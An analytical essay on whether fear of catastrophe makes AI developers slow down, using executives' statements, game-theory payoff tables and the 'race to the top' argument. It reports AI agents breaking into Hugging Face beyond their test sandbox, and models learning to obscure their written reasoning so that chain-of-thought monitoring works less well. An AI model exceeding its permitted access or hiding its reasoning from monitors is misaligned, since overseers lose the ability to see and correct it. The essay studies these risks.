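# Does danger make AI developers more careful? Leaders' claims, race theory and the evidence

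## Speed, safety and the kinds of pressure on AI developers

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is led by Sam Altman; Anthropic, which makes Claude and is led by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis; Elon Musk's xAI; and Meta, the owner of Facebook. Chinese companies such as Moonshot are some months behind. In September 2026, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed calls for more restraint in frontier AI development, while their companies kept competing to build the next model.

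Fear of catastrophe could make competing AI developers safer or faster. A company that fears its own technology has a reason to slow down, but also a reason to develop it before a less trusted rival does.

### Where safety costs time

A safety-speed trade-off is a choice in which time, money or computing power used for safety delays a more capable model or its release. Testing before release is the clearest example. In April 2025 City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had given evaluators six months with GPT-4, its 2023 flagship, but now gave them days with its newest models. OpenAI answered that it still put safety first, through automated tools and tests on "near final" models. The reply has some merit, because a machine can run thousands of test questions overnight and tests on an almost finished model can overlap with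 the last stretch of training, so a shorter schedule need not mean fewer tests. But a biologist checking whether a model would help someone make a weapon can't work as fast as a machine, and some of OpenAI's own researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for that risk.

Computing power poses the same problem, since a chip running a safety experiment cannot train the next model at the same time, and staff cannot do both jobs at once either. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of people from the teams that train and run its models into security, monitoring and alignment (the work of making a model behave as people intend), and is raising the number to well over 100. It also put back the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. That delay would halve a three-month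 lead over a competitor. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

A developer can also hold back a finished model. Anthropic had its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding security flaws in software, in February 2026, but limited them to a small group of cyber defence partners until June, when it had stronger safeguards ready. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's estimate that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Nobody outside the company can check the estimate, but market figures make it plausible. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* notes that models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent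 of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, and that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months, which is roughly as long as Anthropic waited.

Safety does not always require such a large sacrifice, and sometimes a company gives up nothing worth keeping. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model although some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt "off". OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call", according to NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. A delay would have been better for both the product and the public. Security against theft can slow development, but it also protects the company's own interests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes a training delay of over a month to protect model weights, the numbers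 that make up a trained model. Criminals could use stolen weights to do harm, and a rival that obtained them would have the company's main asset.

Investors may not mind the wait either. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. This is weak evidence, though. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that a stock index was adding the company that same day, so funds that track the index had to buy its shares.

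### Competitive pressure, threats to the firm and existential pressure

People who say that "pressure" will make developers careful, or careless, often run together several things that push in different directions.

Competitive pressure is the expected loss of money, talent, influence or position if a rival gets ahead. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. It warns investors that the company's precautions "could slow our capability gains" when rivals accept no such limits. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the document also makes the stronger claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones. Money adds to the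 pressure. Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, a Greek article that relays Reuters, observes that each new capability helps a developer justify its next funding round, data centre or stock market listing. Such pressure can be expected to shorten testing, bring releases forward and leave fewer chips for safety research, except where customers or recruits prefer the more careful company.

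A threat to the firm is a danger to one company's survival or fortunes, such as a lawsuit, a loss of customers or closure. Anthropic tells investors that people harmed by its models could sue it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk of being sued should make a company more careful about harms that a court could trace to it, such as a cyberattack carried out with its model. It should do less to prevent the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Anthropic writes in its prospectus, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Amodei wants to keep liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care, but in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he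 disagrees with those who think that liability alone can ensure safety.

Threats to a firm can also push it to move faster. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers. It owes this money however business goes, so it has to keep selling. Caution can also put a firm at risk. When Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Department of War responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk". The threat of losing customers can encourage both care and speed, because customers may leave after an accident or switch to a better model.

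Existential pressure is the belief that the technology could kill or permanently disempower humanity, including the developer. The prospectus refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Unlike a lawsuit, which affects one defendant, an existential disaster would harm the developer, its rivals and everyone else, and no company could escape it by leaving the business. The pressure works only through threat awareness, which is how far decision-makers know of a danger and believe in it. In 2023, when he thought the models were too weak to do much damage, Amodei saw little sense in slowing down, but by September 2026 he was calling the situation "totally different".

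It is hard to predict how a developer will act when it fears the technology it is building. It might hold a model back or ask governments to regulate the whole industry. It might also speed up if it thinks the technology would be more dangerous if a rival controlled it.

### Two games and their payoffs

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this position. In both, a company and its rival each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

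| Company's choice | Rival's choice | Company's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Company's payoff in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Slow | 4 | 2 |
| Slow | Race | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Race | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, the prisoner's dilemma, a company whose rival slows gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better by 1 either way, so both companies race and each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by slowing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios built on game theory, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas.

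Suppose that fear of disaster cuts the 4 to 2, because beating a slow rival is worth less if the winner may lose control of its AI. Slowing then becomes the best reply to a slow rival, while racing remains the best reply to a racing one. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of choices in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. In one both sides slow, and in the other both race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, has this form because of its dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise disputes that racing serves the racer's own interest. It also cautions that arguments from such tables depend on the order of the payoffs, and that readers should put little weight on the particular numbers. That order depends on what the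 players believe, and a company confident that it can control whatever it builds would still value beating a slow rival at 4.

Public discussion tends to blur the two games. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains its title by saying that AI may be safer if everyone slows together, but that any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. That is true of both games, since a company that slows alone gets 0 in both columns of the table. The games differ in what a company would do if it were certain its rivals had slowed. An opinion article in the Financial Express imagines OpenAI adding six months of safety testing to its next model while Anthropic or Google carries on at full speed. In a prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI would skip the testing even if the others had accepted the same delay, and only an enforced rule could make it do otherwise. In an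 assurance game, OpenAI would do the testing if it had good evidence that the others were waiting too.

Fear should lower the other payoffs too, since a disaster would hit both companies whoever caused it. Suppose we subtract 2 from every outcome in the prisoner's dilemma in which at least one company races. Racing against a slow rival now yields 2, as in the assurance game, while racing together yields −1 and slowing alone yields −2. Racing is still the better reply to a racing rival, by the same margin of 1 as before, because the shared loss lowers both payoffs equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result in a model where the winner takes nearly everything. In that model, a catastrophe of any size fails to deter racing because the shared loss drops out of the condition that determines the equilibrium.

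A private penalty has a different effect, which is why it matters to distinguish a threat to the firm from existential pressure. Suppose only a company that races loses the same 2, as it might through court damages. If both companies race, each still gets −1, but a company that slows alone now gets 0, and slowing is the better choice whatever the rival does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that private liability can deter if it is large enough.

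The cancellation depends on the debatable assumption that two racing companies are no more dangerous than one. Suppose one racing company lowers everyone's payoff by 2 and two lower it by 4. Against a racing rival, a company then gets −3 by racing and −2 by slowing, so fear alone is enough to make it stop racing. Much of the disagreement over restraint by a single developer is about whether its caution lowers the total danger or the rival causes the same disaster anyway.

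In the assurance game, a company's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to slow. If it believes the rival will slow with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3*p* from slowing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from racing, so slowing is better only when *p* is above one half. More fear lowers this threshold. If racing against a slow rival had a payoff of 0 instead of 2, for example, the threshold would be one quarter. But as long as slowing alone is worse than racing together, the company still needs some trust that its rival will slow, however great its fear.

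The requirement is harder to meet when there are more companies. If one racer among four rivals is enough to undo the others' restraint, all four have to slow down. If each independently has an 80 percent chance of slowing, the chance that all four do is about 41 percent, which is below the required one-half.

AI developers have little trust in one another. According to Reporter.gr, deep distrust between Altman and Amodei is the practical obstacle to an agreement on slowing down, which some of their own employees want. Rivals also cannot easily see whether a promise has been kept. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run, and that nobody outside will see the run begin. One proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside examiner with employee-like access who checks whether a developer follows its safety commitments.

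Four views of how developers will behave assume different payoffs. The most hopeful is that developers will take care of their own accord once the danger is plain, since none of them wants a disaster. The second is the "Race to the Top", which Amodei (2026) defends in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and in which recruits and customers favour responsible companies and rivals copy them. The third is that competition prevents any one developer from slowing down alone, which is the premise of "Pacing the Frontier", a petition signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. The fourth is that falling behind is the greater danger. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. One person can hold several of these views. Amodei's essay also calls the commercial race to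 the bottom "very real" and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

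## The view that visible danger will make developers careful

The most hopeful of these views is that developers will take more care once they can see what their models can do. Its clearest advocate is Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist before he left to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which aims to build superintelligence safely. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever predicted "a big change in the way all AI companies approach safety" and said they would become "much more paranoid".

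### Sutskever's prediction

Sutskever starts from the difficulty of imagining AI that does not exist yet. He compares it to being old and frail, which people can talk about and try to picture before they return to a life in which they are well. He thinks most people who work on AI have the same trouble, because the systems they are trying to imagine are so unlike the ones they use every day.

The mistakes of current models make this worse. In one of Sutskever's examples, a model introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. The same model may score very well on hard tests, but it doesn't feel powerful to the person using it. He thinks this explains why companies were not more worried in 2025.

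He concludes that people have to see powerful AI before they will believe in it. An essay about what AI will do may be interesting, he says, but it is "incomparable" to watching an AI do it. This had led him to give more weight to releasing AI in stages, which he said might alter SSI's plans. The company originally planned to go straight for superintelligence and sell nothing on the way, to stay out of the "rat race", his name for the market competition that forces companies into difficult trade-offs.

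Sutskever expects that as AI makes fewer mistakes and its power becomes more visible, companies will grow paranoid, fierce competitors will work together on safety, and governments and the public will want action. He said he had predicted the cooperation about three years earlier, and he thought it had begun in a small way with OpenAI and Anthropic, which tested each other's models in 2025.

He presents this as a prediction and adds, "We'll see if I'm right." He does not say when he expects the change or how capable AI would have to be to bring it about, so it would be hard to show that he was wrong. He also does not claim that paranoia would be enough. He would like companies to have a short list of ideas about what to build, such as AI that cares about all sentient life, and would like some cap on the power of the strongest systems, though he is not sure how to impose one.

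His change of mind about release also has a drawback. Showing the world a powerful model alerts governments and the public, but it also brings the company into the race that SSI hoped to avoid. ChatGPT, for example, showed millions of people what language models could do and gave rivals a reason to build their own.

### Pachocki on the absurdity of racing

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to have gone through the change that Sutskever predicted. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI's internal results lead him to expect that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, and he worries that nobody is prepared. He writes that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". He believes no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling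 responsibly at full speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace, and he says OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling if it needs to.

In terms of the payoff table, Pachocki is saying that a company that understands the stakes no longer values beating a slow rival at 4. But a company can reject racing "at all costs" and still take considerable risks to get ahead. Pachocki also sees a strong argument for training much smarter models quickly, which is that the world will need them for defence.

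He doesn't rely on fear alone to make every developer careful. He wants the slowdowns to last until the industry has shared safety bars, meaning standards that a developer must meet before it continues. He proposes to turn the companies' own safety frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

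The essay also suggests that understanding the danger changes developers' behaviour slowly. Pachocki recalls a night in mid-2023, after experiments had convinced him that OpenAI could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes and wondering how to alert people. He had already internalised a good deal by then, but OpenAI built and sold those models over the next three years. It now directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes, Pachocki writes, that this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He stresses that this does not make a great acceleration the right collective choice. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which a step looks necessary for one company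 but doubtful for all of them together, and OpenAI is taking that step while well aware of the danger.

### Altman and Brockman on danger and conduct

Sam Altman's public statements have shifted as Sutskever's prediction would suggest. In 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Altman complained that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Forkast. At a Senate hearing in May 2025 he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Altman then told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that this was the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally". He added that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" because society would need time to "harden"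 around new capabilities, according to Samaa TV's *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety*. By September he was telling staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

One break-in seems to have changed Altman's position more than years of written warnings did, which fits Sutskever's contrast between an essay and a demonstration. But Altman was under other pressures in the same weeks. OpenAI staff had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, and NDTV's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development* names Pachocki among them. The September staff meeting came days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing. Altman might have said the same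 things because he feared losing his best people, rather than because he feared his models.

The remarks also commit OpenAI to very little. Altman said the industry "may have to" pace itself, and OpenAI, in its reply to the petition, placed the need "at some point in the future". According to the episode notes by Colossus, the podcast's publisher, he also discussed a plan to build a gigawatt of new computing capacity every week. Some of that capacity could serve existing customers or safety research, but the plan would be surprising from a company preparing to slow down.

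Altman came closest to claiming that high stakes bring out good conduct in an interview for Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). "We have risen to this challenge all along the way", he said, while granting that the challenge gets harder as models become more capable. This is a claim about OpenAI's record by the man responsible for it, and it leaves open whether danger made the company behave well.

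Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes the stakes more as a burden. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), he says that as the technology has progressed "everyone feels the weight of the world on them". He suggests this may be part of the background to the personal tensions that peaked in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for a few days. Brockman says he tries to make sure nobody carries the weight alone, so that the company can "rise to that occasion" and still do the basics properly. If he is right, people who feel the stakes strongly may fall out with one another instead of working together to be careful.

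The interviewer also pressed Brockman on why OpenAI had not used its models to attack its own sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to contain the agents. In February 2026 the company had announced a programme of trusted access to its models' hacking abilities because it expected stronger ones. Brockman replied that earlier models would have found much less, and that OpenAI had put some of its best engineers to work on a more secure sandbox early in the year. He also conceded that the company had since gone through "a cultural change in a lot of ways", with much higher standards and teams working more closely together. He now calls safety, security and alignment "almost the bottleneck to development". OpenAI had foreseen the general danger months before July, but that alone did not bring about the change Brockman describes.

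### The promise in OpenAI's Charter

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. The two sides would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within the next two years.

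A promise like this could slow a race if rivals believed it. A leader that expects help from the runner-up can use its lead to work on safety, because nobody is about to overtake it. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival shares its values, whether that rival is ahead and whether AGI is near. The last of these has turned out to be especially hard to judge. Brockman says that OpenAI's founders expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that the idea is now "almost this blurry thing". He thinks most people's threshold is around OpenAI's previous model, its new GPT-6 Astra or the next one.

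On that account, the two years before AGI that OpenAI's clause was written for have already begun and may be over. OpenAI has not stepped aside for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or anyone else. This does not necessarily break the promise, because OpenAI never has to stop as long as it believes that it is in the lead or that its rivals are not careful enough.

### What leaders would have to see and believe

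Danger can make the whole industry careful only if leaders agree on what the danger is and recognise it while they can still act. Their views of it differ. Sutskever says "the whole problem is the power". Pachocki worries most about whether developers can align and monitor their systems. Altman wants society to have time to strengthen its defences, but he is also "terrified" of a world in which people use fear of AI to restrict it to a small group.

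Being careful means something different for each of these fears. A company worried about misaligned AI would train its next model more slowly. One worried about cyberattacks might rush to give a strong model to the people who defend computer systems, and Brockman argues that tight restrictions on such models slow defenders down. Someone who fears concentrated power will want wide release. The leaders could all become as paranoid as Sutskever expects and still disagree about what to do next.

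Each company must also believe that its rivals have seen the danger. Suppose the payoff in the assurance game from racing against a rival that slows is cut to 0. A company that puts the chance of its rival slowing at 20 percent expects 0.6 from slowing and 0.8 from racing, so it races even though it fears the danger. If a public accident raises its estimate to 40 percent, it expects 1.2 from slowing and 0.6 from racing, so it slows.

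This gives some support to Sutskever's emphasis on showing the technology. If a laboratory makes a frightening result public, the result can change other companies' view of the danger as well as its own, and each company knows what the others have seen. The petition may help similarly by showing staff at competing companies that their counterparts share their worry. Even so, Altman acknowledged in July that competition between American and Chinese developers would make a global agreement difficult.

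### Dangers that stay hidden

Sutskever's prediction is about AI that feels powerful, but a powerful system may not feel dangerous. The mistakes that now make models seem weak also lead people to check the models' work. Once those mistakes become rare, users may well trust the models more, and developers may see the improvement as progress on safety.

Pachocki gives technical reasons to think that danger will become harder to see. As models surpass people in more ways, developers find it harder to tell exactly how capable the models are. OpenAI checks how its models behave in new situations mainly through chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers examine the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI tries to reward only the outcome, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning.

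Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line it wanted to keep. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. He hopes new research can fix some of these problems. For now, developers are losing some of their ability to see the danger as it grows.

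The usual reply is that gradual deployment will reveal hidden faults. In his interview with Sutskever, Patel says that aircraft and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he doubts that advanced AI will be different. Sutskever agrees that any plan would involve gradual release, even SSI's plan to go straight for superintelligence. If they are right, early systems will cause accidents that are serious enough to frighten developers but small enough to survive. The Hugging Face break-in was arguably one of these.

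This works well for faults that appear in ordinary use and leave time for repair. An airline can ground its fleet after a crash, but it may be impossible to recall an AI system that has escaped human control. A cautious release schedule also does not prevent harm before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, with AI increasingly driving its own development. Developers could therefore face a much more dangerous system before the public has learned anything from a weaker one.

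People may also get used to each step. Sutskever himself says in the interview that "we get used to things pretty fast". Brockman remembers "just feeling the reality of it" in the first week after GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI then waited about six months before launching the model, but it later gave evaluators far less time to test stronger ones.

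## The view that competition can reward safe conduct

Sutskever's prediction depends on developers noticing the danger and continuing to notice it. Dario Amodei's long-standing argument for a "race to the top" depends less on this. Even a company that isn't afraid of its own models may be careful if that attracts customers and staff, or if a more careful rival makes it look bad.

### The argument from 2023 to 2026

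TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei had earlier, while at OpenAI, grown concerned that rapid scaling and market incentives together could undermine safety. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework from a major AI company. A safety framework sets out the safeguards a developer needs before it trains or releases a model with particular capabilities. Anthropic hoped that if other frontier developers adopted the policy as a standard, it might create a race to the top "where competitive incentives are directly channeled into solving safety problems". The policy required Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, so anyone there who wanted to train the next model had a reason to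 finish the safeguards. If every developer had the same rule, the first to solve its safety problems would be the first to train its next model.

That autumn, Amodei extended the hope to governments. *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* describes a race in which "both companies and countries build off each others' ideas". In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that Anthropic had often led on safety and caused other companies to follow, though sometimes a rival did "something great" and Anthropic followed. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values, with the comment that "the market agrees".

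The claims have since become more modest. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its policy in February 2026 and concluded that rivals had adopted similar ones, but that other parts of the plan had failed. Later that year Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, found it "encouraging to see our peers come around" to Anthropic's positions but still asked for binding regulation. He still defends the race to the top in the second of his essays on pacing the frontier, alongside his call for a slower pace.

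### How copying would work

One company adopts a safety practice and makes it public. Customers, recruits, journalists or officials notice and ask its rivals why they don't do the same. The rivals copy the practice to avoid looking worse. The first company then loses its advantage and needs a new practice to stand out again.

The prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows how large the reward for care has to be. Suppose that a visibly more careful company takes business worth *b* from its rival. Racing against a slow rival then yields 4 − *b* instead of 4, and slowing against a racing rival yields *b* instead of 0. If both companies make the same choice, no business changes hands, so they still get 3 each for slowing and 1 each for racing. Whatever the rival does, slowing is better by 1 when *b* is 2, and racing is better by one half when *b* is one half.

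A large enough reward therefore solves the dilemma even if the companies neither fear disaster nor trust each other. It also keeps working once every company has adopted the practice, because the first to drop it would lose customers. But the reward has to exceed what a company gains by skipping the practice, which is 1 in this example. So we should expect safety measures to spread only when companies gain little by skipping them.

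### Business customers

*Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that "businesses value trust and reliability". His sister Daniela goes further in *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, arguing, "No one says, 'We want a less safe product.'" She compares Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash-test studies.

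Some evidence supports this view. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed his company towards Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. A survey by Menlo Ventures gave Anthropic about a third of the business market, against 25 percent for OpenAI. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the numbers. But figures the two companies gave their own investors also put Anthropic ahead in sales to businesses that build on their models, by $3.1 billion to $2.9 billion.

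Kahn attributes those sales largely to Claude's better performance at tasks businesses care about, especially coding, so they don't show that customers were paying for safety. The design company Figma, for instance, chose Claude for one product because its code was "consistently impressive". Rivals' models are considerably cheaper, and Kahn warns that businesses may stop paying extra for Claude as the performance gap narrows.

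Safety and performance overlap. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, observes that many of the steps Anthropic took against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and easier to control. Customers reward these improvements because they benefit from them every day. Amodei is less hopeful about consumer products, where companies that depend on advertising have a reason to make their apps addictive.

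Advertising safety can also backfire. Fortune (2026) recounts how airlines came to avoid even pictures of mountains or night flights, in case they made people think of crashes. Pan Am broke this taboo in the 1980s by promoting its own safety amid threats against transatlantic flights. After a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, killing 270 people, the whole industry stopped using the word "safe", according to one aviation security expert. Airlines still had good reason to avoid crashes, but passengers could hardly reward the safest airline if none of them would talk about safety.

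### Researchers

Daniela Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic's mission gives it a distinct flavour, and that people who love that flavour "are very attracted to Anthropic". Kahn writes that the mission has helped the company keep staff while Meta was reportedly offering experienced researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. All seven founders were still there in December 2025. This is decent evidence that a reputation for safety helps a company keep its staff, but weaker evidence that the company must stay careful to keep them, since many will stay as long as they believe in the mission.

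Anthropic's head of safeguards research resigned in February 2026, three days before the company announced $30 billion in new funding. According to *Anthropic’s $380 Billion Question About Safety and Growth*, a critical commentary, he cited "pressures to set aside what matters most" but named no specific failure. A company that needs employees who care about safety might change its conduct to keep them. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they felt its leaders were not taking the dangers seriously, and they created a new competitor for it.

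### Courts and insurers

Liability can hurt an AI company. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, and Kahn notes that a defeat in court might have bankrupted it. But those authors could prove who had copied their work. Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophic risk. Investors valued the company at $183 billion around the time of the settlement, so it could not have paid for a catastrophe of that size.

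Amodei's doubts about relying on liability alone therefore seem justified. Insurance could help if insurers charged careful developers less, as they do with careful drivers, but they would first need a way to estimate the risk.

### Regulators

At the British summit, Amodei described scaling policies as "a prototype" for regulation. If a government turns the leader's practice into a rule, the leader already complies and the laggards have to catch up. This channel has the best record. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all require frontier developers to have frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund confirm in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for these rules.

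The laws mostly require developers to disclose their plans, which is the less demanding part of the practice. Amodei now says that transparency is "not enough". He wants compulsory testing by outsiders, and he wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

Anthropic's calls for regulation have also made it enemies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning it exaggerated threats to obtain rules that suited it. A race to the top does reward the leader partly by burdening its rivals, so outsiders have a reason to check Anthropic's claims about danger, though those claims may still be true.

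### Did rivals copy the substance of the safety frameworks?

Amodei told the CFR audience that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months of the first RSP. Anthropic's own review makes a more limited claim, naming OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that had published similar frameworks by early 2026.

Organisations other than Anthropic also influenced its rivals' frameworks. Anthropic credits ARC Evals, which tests models for dangerous abilities, with originating the idea. In October 2023 the British government issued a list of best practices for "responsible capability scaling". Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues later assessed Anthropic's policy against that list in *Responsible Scaling*. Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could explain why the frameworks look alike. But Anthropic published its policy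 before the British list appeared, and Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Anthropic probably influenced the content of its rivals' frameworks, while governments gave those companies another reason to produce them.

A company can copy the thresholds and promises in another company's framework without building the safeguards or accepting a delay when they aren't ready. But some safeguards did spread. To meet its own policy, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. It reports that some other companies have since introduced similar ones. Anthropic is judging its own influence here, but a classifier is a working safeguard that outsiders can test by trying to defeat it.

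Anthropic's promise to stop was always conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest major revision of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause". The first version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second also covered a rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's were therefore copying a conditional promise, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026.

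The thresholds were also hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. Each threshold also triggered expensive safeguards, so a company had a reason not to admit that it had reached one.

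Many rivals copied the form but only part of the substance, which is roughly what one would expect from the payoffs. Anthropic has now promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. That should help good, affordable ideas spread. Security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model costs much more, and Anthropic now treats it only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

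### Risks that buyers cannot see or do not bear

A bank can test whether a model invents figures or leaks a client's data, but it has no good way to test whether the model would help one user in a million start an epidemic. Even the developer can't be sure. Dario Amodei told the CFR audience that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people". Daniela Amodei's analogy with crash tests suggests that published tests let buyers compare products, and independent safety benchmarks support the view that Claude is more secure, according to Kahn. But no laboratory can reproduce an AI system's escape from human control the way a crash test reproduces the accident a car buyer worries about.

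Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, whereas the buyer of a car may also be the one who crashes it. If a safeguard costs a customer $10, spares that customer $2 of expected harm and spares everyone else $100, the customer won't pay for it, even though its benefits far exceed its cost. Business customers do care about some harms to outsiders, if only to protect their reputations. A bank, for example, doesn't want its chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. That concern doesn't extend to accidents during training, which don't involve the customer's product.

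Amodei's examples of Anthropic's good conduct support the objection. He told the CFR audience that the company had studied the inner workings of its models for about four years although the work had "no commercial value". Just before ChatGPT appeared, it also delayed the first release of Claude by roughly six months, which he thinks had "real commercial consequences". These are good reasons to think Anthropic was sincere. But they also show that it put safety ahead of commercial gain out of conviction, and a rival without that conviction would have little reason to do the same.

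### Another company in the race

A safety-minded company that joins the race also adds a competitor. In the earlier example of four developers, each 80 percent likely to slow, the chance that all of them did was about 41 percent. Adding a fifth, equally careful developer lowers that chance to 33 percent. But if the newcomer's example makes each of the other four 90 percent likely to slow, the chance rises to about 52 percent. The case for joining therefore depends on how much the newcomer influences the others.

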